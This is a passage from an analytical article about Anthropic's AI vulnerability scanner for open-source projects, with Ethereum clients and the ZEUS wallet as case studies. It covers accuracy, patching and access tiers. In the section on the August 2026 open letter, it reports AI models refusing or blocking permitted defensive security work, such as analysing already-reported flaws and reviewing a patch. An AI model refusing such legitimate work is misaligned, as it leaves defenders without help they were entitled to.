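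A bigger problem is that Anthropic does not appear to have published how it chose the 97 findings. If it chose them at random, the test is a fair guide to the scanner's severe findings. But if it chose findings with a working reproduction, or those the model was most confident in, the test measured the scanner's best work, and a typical bundle of reports would be worse. The service has also changed since the early version, perhaps for the better.

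The testers also didn't assess findings that the scanner had rated medium or low. Those could make up most of what a project receives, because in Anthropic's scans up to May, the model rated 27% of its candidates high or critical.

### The larger review of Claude's findings

The outside firms reviewed far more findings from Anthropic's earlier scans. By 22 May they had checked 1,900 and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the scanner's 87.6%, because the firms counted a finding as valid if the bug was real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers were unlikely to fix it. On that basis the scanner would score 96 out of 97.

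The share of valid findings has risen since then, to 94.2% on 2 November and almost 96% for the findings reviewed after 22 May. Better models or a change in which candidates the firms received may explain the rise. Anthropic also warns that the firms sometimes misjudge a finding, and considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure of impact.

The May sample was not random, because Anthropic prioritizes severe findings. The model had rated about 92% of the reviewed findings high or critical, compared with 27% of all candidates. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a similar caveat from Echo, a software supply chain company, that the 90.8% may describe only the best candidates.

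Limited evidence suggests that the lesser findings are also mostly real. Anthropic reported separately that 1,587 of 1,752 severe findings were valid. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 148 findings of medium or low severity, of which about 139 were valid. But Anthropic checked a few of the severe findings itself, so the two sets of figures may not match exactly, and 148 is less than 1% of the nearly 17,000 lesser candidates it had at the time.

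Press accounts of this review differ on how many projects Anthropic had scanned. Help Net Security's article gives 281, but that is the number of projects to which Anthropic had disclosed vulnerabilities by 22 May. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic*, a news article about the May figures, correctly reports that it had scanned more than 1,000. The mistake makes a typical scan look much more productive than it was, because the 23,019 candidates average 82 per project across 281 projects but only about 23 across 1,000.

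### Severity ratings are less reliable

Even when a model finds a real flaw, it may misjudge how serious the flaw is. Of the 1,587 severe findings that reviewers confirmed as real, 1,094 kept a high or critical rating, and the other 493 (31%) were less serious than the model had estimated.

Echo found the same tendency in 27 published flaws with entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It compared the model's ratings with those from independent scoring and the projects' maintainers:

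| Severity | Model's rating | Rating after assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The ratings disagreed in 14 cases, and the model had overstated the severity in 13 of them. For example, it rated a flaw critical in Temporal Server, which companies use to run long sequences of automated tasks. The maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Such conditions are hard to see in source code because they depend on how people set up and run the software.

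Overstated severity matters because maintainers often work through the most severe reports first. Suppose a project receives 40 reports rated high or critical, and they are as accurate as the severe findings in the May review. About 25 would deserve their rating, 11 would be real but less serious, and four would be invalid. The scanner's own test suggests that fewer than one of the 40 would be invalid. Either way, maintainers would not know which reports were wrong until they checked them, so it is reasonable to use the model's rating to choose which reports to check first, but they would need a better basis for deciding what to fix.

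The model can also rate flaws too low. It did so with a flaw in jq, a data-processing tool, which was one of Echo's 14 cases. A team that read only the critical reports could miss a flaw like that.

### Flaws the scanner misses

All these tests measure precision, which is the share of reported flaws that are real. A project also needs to know the scanner's recall, the share of its real flaws that the scanner finds:

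precision = real flaws reported ÷ all flaws reported

recall = real flaws reported ÷ all real flaws in the code

If a program has 50 flaws and its only report is correct, precision is 100% and recall is 2%. Recall is much harder to measure than precision because nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains.

AI models' scores on the CyberGym benchmark rose from under 20% to over 85%, which some coverage of OSS Scanner wrongly describes as an improvement in the scanner's detection rate. In the benchmark's main task, a model gets a description of a known flaw and the unpatched code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. OSS Scanner has to find flaws that nobody has described, so the share it finds could be much lower.

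CyberGym also tested whether models could find new flaws, and they succeeded far less often than they did with known ones. The Decoder's October 2025 article *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 found new vulnerabilities about 2% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 about 5%. With repeated attempts, Sonnet 4.5 found new flaws in more than a third of projects. Today's models are much stronger, so these numbers don't indicate how well the scanner performs now.

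A more recent experiment suggests that even a strong model misses flaws that others catch. Echo had three models search the same three open-source packages: Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. They flagged 121 distinct potential issues, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*. Only one issue was flagged by all three models, 20 were flagged by two, and 100 were each flagged by only one.

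Many of the 121 may not be real, but the models also differed on findings that passed further checks. Echo ran automated tests on 55 findings rated high or critical, and 42 passed. Claude Mythos produced 25 of the 42, more than the other two models combined. But on one package, GPT-5.6 Sol produced six of the seven findings that passed, and on another, GLM-5.3 found six validated issues that the other two missed.

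Each model ran only once, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Echo also used its own search software rather than Anthropic's, and no maintainer had confirmed the results. Still, the experiment suggests an attacker with a different model could find flaws that OSS Scanner missed.

Even a scan of a well-studied project can be hard to interpret. Claude Mythos found only one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and SecurityWeek reports that experts disagreed about why. The model may have missed flaws, or curl may have had few to find.

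### Accuracy on blockchain code

Anthropic does not appear to have named the 48 projects in its test, so they may not have included any blockchain software. As of 2 November, its public list of CVE records includes no Ethereum client or Bitcoin wallet. The list leaves out flaws that are still private, so Anthropic may have scanned one.

About two-thirds of the listed flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, or keeps using memory it has already released. These errors are common in C and C++ programs and fairly easy to confirm, because special test builds stop with an error when one occurs. Nethermind's platform, .NET, normally prevents them, and so does Go, the language of the LND node inside ZEUS. A high success rate on memory errors may therefore be a poor guide to how far reports on either project can be trusted.

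The most serious flaws in a client or wallet may not cause a crash. An Ethereum client that calculates a balance incorrectly, for example, may keep running. To recognise the mistake, a model has to compare the result with what Ethereum's specification requires, and the public test suites can help with that. Much of a wallet's behaviour has no such reference, so a model might have to infer what the developers intended from the code and documentation.

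Some of the published findings are closer to blockchain work, such as errors in how the cryptographic libraries wolfSSL and Botan check signatures or certificates. Both projects received advisories for these errors. Claude can evidently find serious mistakes in security code that are not memory errors. It is still unknown how often it does so in a blockchain client, and how many false reports come with each real one.

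### What maintainers make of the reports

Some experienced maintainers rate Claude's reports highly. OpenSSL's Anton Arapov called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling", but said Anthropic's, including raw model output, were as good as reports from people and sometimes better. Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security, ran scans based on Claude Mythos on two Apache Software Foundation projects. The foundation found the results specific and well reasoned, which persuaded it to study how to use such scans well.

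These opinions are useful because they come from people who had to act on the reports, but they are favourable examples. Anthropic published Arapov's comment to promote the service, and OpenSSL and Apache have more security expertise than most open-source projects. A less experienced volunteer might find a convincing but incorrect report much harder to reject.

Other projects are struggling with the number of AI reports from all sources. UA.News' *Anthropic launches free AI scanner for open-source projects*, citing The Verge, names Google and Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, among those dealing with a sharp increase. In May the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), a set of recommended practices that it developed with maintainers and others affected by the "deluge". Apache points out that anyone can now run a capable model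 on a project's code and forward whatever it produces. Many of these reports are unhelpful, and even the good ones can take too much of a maintainer's time.

Better accuracy alone won't solve that problem. Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Those complaints came while Anthropic was still reviewing many of its reports before sending them. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of its reports by 22 May, but only 71% by 2 November. Some of the later reports may have been too recent for a reply, but the drop would also be expected if maintainers were falling behind.

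Anthropic has responded by making the unreviewed reports optional. It has also promised to refine the scanner in response to feedback, according to *Anthropic Announces Free AI-Powered Vulnerability Scanner For Open Source Projects*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET. These measures are reasonable for projects that choose to enrol, but they don't address the unsolicited reports that maintainers receive from others.

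## What a flaw and its repair involve in a client and a wallet

A flaw that stops enough Ethereum clients can keep the network from finalising transactions, and a flaw in a wallet can cause its users to lose money permanently. In both cases, a patch works only once people install it.

### The Nethermind flaw of early 2026

On 25 February 2026 Octane Security, a company that uses AI to search blockchain software for flaws, announced that its tool had found a high-severity bug in Nethermind. DL News' *AI-powered audit uncovers ‘high-severity’ bug in Ethereum software* reports that nearly 40% of Ethereum validators used the client and that an attacker could have caused them to miss blocks. Octane said that Nethermind fixed the bug before anyone exploited it and that the Ethereum Foundation paid a $50,000 bounty for the report.

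The tool had human help in Octane's wider work on Ethereum clients. In an audit contest before Fusaka, a 2025 Ethereum upgrade, a pseudonymous researcher called Guhu reviewed the bugs that the tool flagged. Their joint entry of 17 issues came fourth and won $70,633, and client teams fixed 16 of the issues. OSS Scanner's reports reach maintainers without a researcher filtering them first, so the contest result is weak evidence of how the scanner would do on the same code.

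The public account of the bug comes from Octane, which sells AI security work. Neither Nethermind nor the Ethereum Foundation appears to have published its own. Octane's announcement, quoted in ForkLog's *AI Audit Uncovers Critical Bug in Ethereum Client* (2026), is narrower than some of the coverage. It says the bug could have stopped "local block production" for 38% of validators. A validator produces a block locally when its own client assembles the transactions. Many validators instead take ready-made blocks from specialist builders, and some of those validators might have kept working.

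Missing a block is also less serious than missing a vote. Ethereum validators take turns proposing blocks, so if those with 38% of the stake missed theirs, about 38 in every 100 turns would produce no block. Payments would take longer and the affected validators would lose income, but they could still vote on everyone else's blocks. Octane also warned of "inactivity leak" penalties, but Ethereum imposes those on validators that fail to vote during a long interruption, so a bug that stopped only block production would not normally trigger them.

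### When 40% of the votes disappear

Validators vote to make blocks final, which means that nobody can reverse them without sacrificing a huge amount of staked ether. A block becomes final only if validators with at least two thirds of the stake vote for it. Suppose a different bug stopped 40% of the stake from voting:

votes available = 100% − 40% = 60%

votes needed = 66.7%

The remaining validators would keep adding blocks, but the new blocks would not become final. An exchange that credits deposits only once they are final would have to make its customers wait. Any outage affecting more than a third of the stake would have the same effect.

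Ethereum has a slow way out of this, which is the inactivity leak. It reduces the stake of the absent validators until those still voting hold two thirds of what remains. If x is the absent stake that is left:

60 ÷ (60 + x) = 2/3, so x = 30

The absent validators would lose a quarter of their stake, going from 40 units to 30. The penalties start small and grow, so this would take roughly two weeks, and developers would probably release a fix long before then. When a Nethermind bug took down validators in January 2024, the developers resolved it within four hours, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug*. CoinDesk's *Bug That Took Down 8% of Ethereum's Validators Sparks Worries* (2024) puts the share affected at 8%. Ethereum could keep finalising blocks because the other 92% was far more than the two thirds required.

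### Wrong answers are worse than a halt

Operators soon notice a client that has stopped. A client that accepts an invalid block, such as one that credits an account with ether that doesn't exist, may appear to be working normally. Its validators then vote for a chain that all the other clients reject. The effect depends on how much stake relies on the faulty client:

| Share of stake | If the client stops | If it accepts an invalid block |
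|---|---|---|
| Less than a third | The others keep finalising blocks | The others finalise the correct chain |
| Between one third and two thirds | No new blocks become final | The network splits and neither side can finalise |
| More than two thirds | No new blocks become final | The invalid chain can become final |

Ethereum's developers most want to avoid the bottom right-hand case. Validators that have finalised the wrong chain can't simply switch to the right one, because Ethereum punishes conflicting votes. Adrian explains in *Ethereum Client-Diversität* that they may lose part of their stake or face an expensive exit and re-entry. He is writing about consensus clients, but the arithmetic also applies to execution clients, because a consensus client relies on the execution client it is paired with to check the transactions.

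The Ethereum Foundation's bounty rules use similar thresholds. A flaw that could easily split off more than 5% of the network counts as medium severity, and one that could split off more than 33% counts as high.

So it matters whether Nethermind's share is above or below a third, and the available figures disagree. *Client diversity*, a guide on Ethereum's website, puts Nethermind at 38% and Geth at 41%, but it dates those shares to October 2025 and warns that they may be out of date. Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics*, an undated live count, lists Nethermind on 1,477 of 5,515 computers, or 26.8%. That count can't answer the question either, because it measures computers, not stake.

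Measurements of consensus clients are even less consistent. On 16 September 2026, one website showed three estimates, which Adrian reports put the leading client at 99.83%, 51.32% and 53.86% of the network. The leading client was not the same in all three. Given this uncertainty, Nethermind's developers would be prudent to assume that a bug in their client could stop Ethereum from finalising blocks, although other clients make it unlikely that such a bug could finalise an invalid chain.

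### What a wallet can lose

A wallet bug can empty the wallet, though it can't stop Bitcoin. The network accepts any transaction with a valid signature, whether the owner or a thief produced it, and nobody has the authority to cancel a transaction once it is in the blockchain. The victim's main hope is that the thief returns the coins or deposits them at an exchange, which might freeze them.

Mistakes in how a wallet handles keys, payments or Lightning connections tend to be expensive, though no published finding suggests that ZEUS has such a flaw.

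- **Keys.** A wallet has to generate a key that nobody can guess, and then keep it away from other apps, error logs and unprotected backups. Mistakes in generating keys are especially bad because an update can't strengthen a key that already exists. In August 2013, developers learned that a flaw in Android's random-number generator had made some Bitcoin keys guessable. Users had to update their wallets, create new keys and move their coins.
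- **Payments.** The recipient, amount and fee on the screen must match what the wallet signs. Even the units can cause trouble. Lightning software often counts in thousandths of a satoshi, while the blockchain uses whole satoshis, so a wallet that confused the two could pay a thousand times too much.
- **Lightning.** A bug that makes a wallet publish an outdated split could cost the user everything in the channel. A wallet that controls a node elsewhere also stores a credential for that node, and a thief with a sufficiently powerful credential could spend the node's money without ever seeing its private keys.

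Some failures are much milder. If ZEUS just failed to open, a user with a backup could recover ordinary bitcoin in another wallet. Lightning funds are harder to recover, because the recovery words for an LND wallet restore its keys but not its channels. The user also needs a separate channel backup, and usually some cooperation from the node at the other end of each channel.

### Repairing a client

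If Anthropic accepted Nethermind and sent it a report of a crash, the team would first have to find out whether the crash was real. The Ethereum Foundation's Protocol Security team already does this kind of checking, because it runs AI agents on the network's code. The effort goes mainly into triage, as the title of a post about that work, *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026), suggests. The agents found real bugs, including one that let a remote computer crash software using gossipsub, a component for passing messages between machines. According to *AI Agents & Ethereum Protocol Security* (Mathew, 2026), the Foundation accepts such reports only if someone else can reproduce the flaw in the code that ships.

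A careless patch to an Ethereum client can be worse than the original bug. Suppose an unusual but valid transaction crashes Nethermind. The quickest patch might reject all such transactions, but other clients would still accept them, so the next block containing one would split the network. The patched client must still produce the result that Ethereum's rules require, so developers rerun the public test suites before a release.

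Next, the team publishes a new version and asks operators to install it. Each operator has to restart the client, which may mean missing a few votes. A company with thousands of validators has good reason to try the new version on a few machines first, since a faulty update could take all its validators offline at once.

The blockchain security company CertiK found weaknesses in Besu, another Ethereum execution client, that could have made nodes unstable. Besu's developers released the fixes on 27 July 2026 and urged operators to install them without delay (Faridi, 2026, *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability*). They published the full technical descriptions on 14 August, which gave operators 18 days to update before attackers could read them.

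The network doesn't need every operator to update before finality is safe. If Nethermind has 38% of the stake and an attacker can stop every unpatched copy, the unpatched share must fall to about 33%:

(38 − 33.3) ÷ 38 ≈ 12%

Updating about an eighth of Nethermind's stake would therefore be just enough for the rest of the network to keep finalising blocks. A few large operators might manage that in a day, but anyone still running the old version could still lose income.

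### Repairing a wallet

A wallet has no such threshold. Every user with the old version remains exposed, even if 99% of the others have updated.

ZEUS would also have to work out whose code contains the flaw. If the flaw were in the embedded LND node, ZEUS would have to wait for LND's maintainers to release a fixed version, then build that version into the app, test it and release its own update. If LND's fix became public first, attackers could study the flaw while ZEUS users were still waiting for the update. The two teams could avoid this by preparing their releases together in private.

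The update then has to reach users' phones. App stores may review it first, and some users turn off automatic updates or rarely open the app. As a hypothetical example, suppose a wallet has 10,000 users and half of those with the old version update each week. After four weeks, 625 would still have the old version. The number might be higher in a real wallet, because the last few users often take longer to update.

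If the flaw is in a node's software, someone who uses ZEUS to manage a node at home has to update the node separately from the app. After a key leak, users would have to move their money to new keys as well as update the app, and the developers would have to persuade them to do it without making the warning look like a scam.

### Why a patch can help attackers

A patch to open-source software shows which lines the developers changed. An attacker can use those changes to work out what was wrong and attack people who have not updated. This used to take considerable skill and time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, says AI has made it easier to turn a patch into an attack, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

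Developers can reduce the risk by writing the patch in a private copy of the repository, releasing the finished software as soon as the change becomes public, and holding back the explanation. Posting the scanner's proposed patch as an ordinary pull request and leaving it open for discussion would be a mistake.

Secrecy also carries a risk, since operators may delay installing an update if they don't know it fixes something serious. In 2020, Geth's developers quietly fixed a flaw that could make their client disagree with others. That November, somebody triggered it by accident, and computers running older versions split from the rest of the network. They included machines at Infura, a company many Ethereum apps relied on for their connection. Besu's approach seems a better compromise, because its developers said the update was urgent but withheld the details for 18 days.

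### The backlog of fixes

Most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects have no known patch. According to Anthropic, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (6%) by 22 May 2026 and 629 of 5,087 (12%) by 2 November. Anthropic adds that many users may not have installed those patches.

Infosecurity Magazine reports far fewer fixes for the same date, with 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Both figures come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity's review of Anthropic's public ledger for VulnCheck. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two sources and found that the 217 are patched flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw that Anthropic knows has a released patch. The ledger had lagged from the beginning. In June, VulnCheck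 found 27 fixed entries in it, while Anthropic counted 97. The 629 figure is therefore the better guide to how many patches exist.

Garrity also found that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November, while Anthropic's total findings rose by 11,813. That comparison is a little unfair, because maintainers can't fix findings Anthropic hasn't sent them, and Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. KIberblick points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its review by advertising its own products, which may explain the harsh tone but doesn't make the numbers wrong.

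Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Many reports were still early in their 90-day period, some maintainers had released fixes without announcing them, and the reports were adding work for people who already had too much. The first reason still matters because the ledger grew from 2,736 to 7,349 entries in the eight weeks before 2 November, so many reports had probably been with maintainers for less than two months.

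But time can't easily explain the whole backlog. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of the 1,596 reports that maintainers had by then. Anthropic later removed some reports as duplicates, so the true share could be higher, but many of the patches were probably for newer reports. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that in November Anthropic was giving maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day deadline.

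Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such bugs it had reported. An average over only the patched bugs would leave out the slow repairs, so two weeks may understate how long a repair normally takes.

Some of the unpatched reports are wrong and will never need a fix. According to VulnCheck, of 34 Anthropic reports that curl's maintainers had published, they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and were still assessing nine. Since 26 October curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, which saves its maintainers from handling them confidentially. That policy would be riskier for a wallet project, because a flaw first reported as minor could turn out to expose someone's money.

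Paid staff and a manageable number of reports seem to help projects fix flaws. Companies using Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, and Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code. KIberblick, a small AI scanning service that checks each finding before reporting it, says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. These favourable figures come from organisations describing their own products, but the explanation is plausible. Nethermind has a company behind it, so it may be able to work closer to that pace.

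VulnCheck counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited only two. That is somewhat reassuring for projects with a backlog, but less so for wallet developers, because a thief can use a single good flaw to steal money directly.

### Losses that no scan prevents

Some of the largest thefts in crypto did not depend on a flaw in the code. ZippFeed's *Anthropic Mythos AI Pushes Crypto Audit Cost Toward Zero*, a summary of a CoinDesk report, says that the losses at Drift, Ronin and Bybit came from social engineering (deceiving people into giving an attacker access or doing what the attacker wants), stolen keys and manipulated signing. David Schwed of the blockchain security company SVRN told CoinDesk that "no code scanner stops an authorized signer."

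A ZEUS user could lose money in the same way. Someone posing as customer support might ask for the user's recovery words and use them to restore the wallet on another phone. Every signature would be valid, and ZEUS would have worked as its developers intended. A fake copy of the app could also collect the words, and a scan of the real app would not reveal the fake.

People can also approve a payment without understanding what they are signing, for instance because an attacker has changed what their screen shows. A separate signing device with its own display gives them another chance to check. For larger sums, a wallet can require several people to sign, which helps only if they check the payment independently.

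Ethereum validators have a similar problem. They normally keep their voting keys in software separate from Nethermind, so even a perfect execution client would not protect an operator who stored those keys carelessly. A thief could use the keys to cast conflicting votes, which would cost the operator part of their stake.

Attackers could also target the maintainers' accounts. Someone who stole the credentials for publishing releases could distribute a malicious version of Nethermind or ZEUS without changing the public source code, so OSS Scanner could examine every line in the repository and find nothing wrong. Reproducible builds offer some protection because they let other people compile the public code and check that the result matches the released program.

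## How the scanner differs from access to the model

OSS Scanner sends a project the flaws Anthropic's models find whenever Anthropic runs a scan. A team with direct access to a model can also ask its own questions, test a patch before releasing it and examine private code. Bitcoin companies and developers publicly asked for this kind of access in August 2026, a week after a service that several wallets relied on had shut down and blamed attackers using AI.

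### Boltz and PayPerQ

Boltz ran a service that let people swap bitcoin on the blockchain for bitcoin on Lightning or on Liquid, a separate network for bitcoin payments. On 3 August 2026 the company switched it off "until further notice". According to The Defiant's *Bitcoin Bridge Boltz Halts Swaps Indefinitely, Citing AI-Assisted Attacks*, Boltz said it had seen months of automated, AI-assisted probing and had dealt with several exploits, and that "attackers now iterate faster than a team our size can find and patch."

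The shutdown led ZEUS to take its own copy of Boltz's open-source software offline too. That gave ZEUS a recent reason to worry about code it did not write, though it doesn't mean that anyone had attacked ZEUS or that the shutdown led to its application two months later.

Boltz said its customers lost nothing. In its swaps, either both halves of the exchange go through or each side can take its money back, so the company never held customers' funds. The attackers took Boltz's own money, and Boltz was a five-person business without major outside investors.

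PayPerQ, which sells access to AI models for small bitcoin payments, also suspected that AI was used in repeated attacks on its service. Both accounts come from the companies themselves. Boltz does not appear to have published technical evidence, and outsiders can't easily tell an attacker who uses AI from one who is just fast.

Boltz regularly published a signed notice that it had received no secret legal demands, but it missed the renewal due on 30 July. Protos' *Did Bitcoin bridge Boltz silently warn of a government takeover?* reports that one critic, Adam Simecka, took this as a sign that a government had seized control and that the AI attack was a cover story. The missed deadline is weak evidence of a takeover because it fell during an emergency. Boltz renewed the notice on 5 August and reported no requests from anyone.

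Other attacks that year make Boltz's account plausible but don't confirm it. In April, hackers stole almost $600 million in two crypto thefts. According to Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026), the forensics firm TRM Labs concluded that the hackers appeared to have used AI to select targets and design exploits.

Boltz's founders have since left. Bitcoin News reports that an unnamed group of "veteran Bitcoiners" took over with new money and engineers, but there is no public sign that swaps have resumed. JAN3, the company behind the Aqua wallet, launched a replacement called Indra in September. 21 Milioni di Chiacchiere's *Il sostituto di Boltz per Aqua wallet sotto attacco* (2026) reports a denial-of-service attack on Indra within hours of the launch. Such attacks are meant to make a service unavailable, often by flooding it with requests, and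 don't necessarily involve AI.

### The appeal of August 2026

Boltz shut down during a week of large thefts from Coldcard, a device for storing Bitcoin keys. A 2021 mistake in Coldcard's software had made some keys guessable. In *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack*, Grigera Naón (2026) put the losses at $116 million by 3 August.

Volunteers responded by forming the Bitcoin Red Team, led by a developer known as Calle and by Rob Hamilton, chief executive of the insurer AnchorWatch. The team used AI to search Bitcoin's open-source code for flaws. By 8 August it had scanned 501 projects and had 7,958 findings, 1,280 of them rated high or critical, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Chinese AI Beats Restricted OpenAI and Anthropic Cybersecurity Models, Bitcoin Industry Warns*. Maintainers had confirmed many of the severe ones. Most of the computing spending went to Chinese models that anyone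 can download, mainly Kimi K3.

On 10 August the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, published an open letter to the leading AI companies. More than 70 organisations signed it, including exchanges, mining firms, open-source groups and companies that store bitcoin for customers. They asked for:

- early access to models with strong cybersecurity abilities
- enough computing power to use them
- secure environments for reviewing code
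- direct contact with the AI companies' security teams

Some developers already had access to strong American models, but the models refused to help. Hamilton had passed OpenAI's identity checks, yet its system stopped him from analysing code whose flaws he had already reported. Days later he got access to a specialised cybersecurity model, which blocked him within 19 minutes. Francis Pouliot of the exchange Bull Bitcoin said a Chinese model found a flaw that could have let a thief steal money, demonstrated it on a private test network and helped to patch it. The American models he paid for refused to review the patch.

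A weaker model is more useful than a stronger one that refuses to answer, so these anecdotes don't show that the Chinese models are better at security work. The signatories themselves described the freely available models as less capable.

OpenAI helped the volunteers use its own scanning system, Bitcoin News reports, and Hamilton thought the higher cost was worthwhile for the most important code.

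Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the letter directly. Crypto companies had felt left out since April, when Protos' *Secret Claude model ‘better than all but the most skilled humans’* reported that none of them were among Project Glasswing's first members. A Bitcoin developer asked Anthropic why and got no answer. On 21 August, eleven days after the letter, Anthropic announced its fund for open-source security and said it would open Claude Mythos to more vetted defenders. Both measures were for defenders in general, so they may be unrelated to the letter.

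### Findings or access

Suppose Nethermind rewrites the code that checks incoming blocks. If it relies on OSS Scanner, it publishes the change and waits for Anthropic's next scan. If it has direct access to the model, its developers can ask about the change before the release, correct the model's mistakes about the design, and ask again.

Direct access is especially useful when developers are keeping a security patch private until its release. OSS Scanner doesn't accept private code, so it could examine the patch only once attackers could too. Developers could use a model they control to check the patch for gaps before releasing it. They could also use it to examine private server settings, which matter to ZEUS because it runs services as well as an app.

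Calle concluded from the Red Team's work that every project needs its own permanent system for AI audits. OSS Scanner only partly meets that need, because Anthropic controls the scans.

Projects without access to the model can still do some security work with the ordinary Claude models. Anyone can use these to review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts. In early October, Anthropic also listed finding vulnerabilities in one's own code as a permitted use. The models' safeguards are more likely to interrupt someone who tries to confirm a flaw by exploiting it. OSS Scanner can help with that step because its reports may include a working reproduction.

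In August Anthropic explained why it supplies results instead of the model. It argued that the greatest risk comes from users with direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. The risk is much lower if users can receive only a specific output, such as a patch or an alert.

This argument is good but incomplete. A maintainer who receives scanner reports can't tell the model to attack a bank, or to keep refining an exploit until it works against a live system. But a reproduction of an unfixed flaw is more dangerous than a patch or an alert. Much of OSS Scanner's safety comes from scanning only the maintainer's own project and checking who the maintainer is, though a dishonest maintainer like the XZ Utils attacker could pass that check.

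Defenders lose speed and control. They can't ask the model about a finding, try several repairs with it or point it at the code that worries them most. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, says safety rules that bind defenders but not attackers are "friendly fire". That objection is strongest where attackers already have a comparable model. Where the restricted model is much better than theirs, opening it to everyone would help attackers too, and restricting it gives defenders time.

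Boltz had already run security scans and decided after reviewing them that it couldn't safely restart, so more findings alone would probably not have saved it. Direct access to a stronger model might have helped its engineers write and test repairs faster. But the founders said they lacked the resources to withstand the attacks in the long run, and a model would not have solved that.

### The Cyber Verification Program

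Anthropic also offers direct access to people whose identity and work it has checked. Its Cyber Verification Program used to relax the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models only. Since the revision of 6 October 2026, all three tiers have included Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current terms:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised simulated attacks, developing exploits | Authorised simulated attacks on critical infrastructure |
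| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None |

An individual maintainer can get access to Claude Mythos without belonging to a large company. They need a paid Claude plan, a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. The identity check may put off developers who work under pseudonyms, as some in crypto do. Pro subscribers also have to buy credits to use Mythos, whereas OSS Scanner is free.

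Defense members must also use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and replace the keys their programs use to reach Claude at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they will need authentication that resists phishing, and Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys. By default, Anthropic also retains members' data to monitor for misuse, which a team discussing an unfixed flaw may dislike.

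Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block permitted work after approval, much as OpenAI's blocked Hamilton, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time. Governments can also interrupt access. In June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that this came three days after Fable 5's launch. Mythos 5 was available again by August. OSS Scanner also runs on Anthropic's models, so a similar order could interrupt its scans.

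### Which tier would suit Nethermind or ZEUS

Defense is the natural choice for both projects. It covers confirming vulnerabilities, and every tier lets members work on their own code, products and infrastructure. Either project could apply as a company, or a ZEUS maintainer could apply individually. There is no public sign that either has applied.

The LND node inside ZEUS is a less clear case because another team maintains LND. Anthropic counts independent bug-bounty research and coordinated disclosure as internal use, so ZEUS might be able to investigate a flaw in LND and report it privately.

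Nethermind might also qualify for the Red Team tier. A company can apply as a security firm if it has, for example, a recent credit for a published vulnerability or a recognised testing accreditation. Nethermind sells smart contract audits, but it would have to show that it does the offensive testing the tier is for. It would also need separate approval to use the models on customers' code.

ZEUS would have more difficulty qualifying for Red Team unless it has a dedicated testing team. An in-house team must show proof of its testers' skills and evidence of its organisation's security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year.

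Neither Nethermind nor ZEUS looks likely to get Specialized access. Anthropic reserves it for work on power grids, flight systems, transfers between banks and similar systems, and reviews applicants together with the US government. Ethereum moves large sums, but Anthropic's examples don't include blockchains.

Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks in every tier, which could hinder legitimate work even in the Defense tier. A flaw that lets a stranger crash an Ethereum client can be used for such an attack. Reproducing the crash on a private copy is ordinary defensive work, but an automatic safeguard might not distinguish it from an attack.

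A project could reasonably use both services. OSS Scanner would search the project's public code for free, and a developer with Defense access could check the reports and test the patches in private.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Anthropic has said that AI may favour attackers in the near term. *Expanding Project Glasswing*, its June post, ends with the hope of "a permanent advantage for defenders." Both could happen, because attackers can use a new model immediately while defenders need time to repair old code.

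An attacker needs only one flaw that defenders have missed. If a program has n flaws, the chance that an attacker finds at least one that is still open is:

1 − [1 − a(1 − d)]ⁿ

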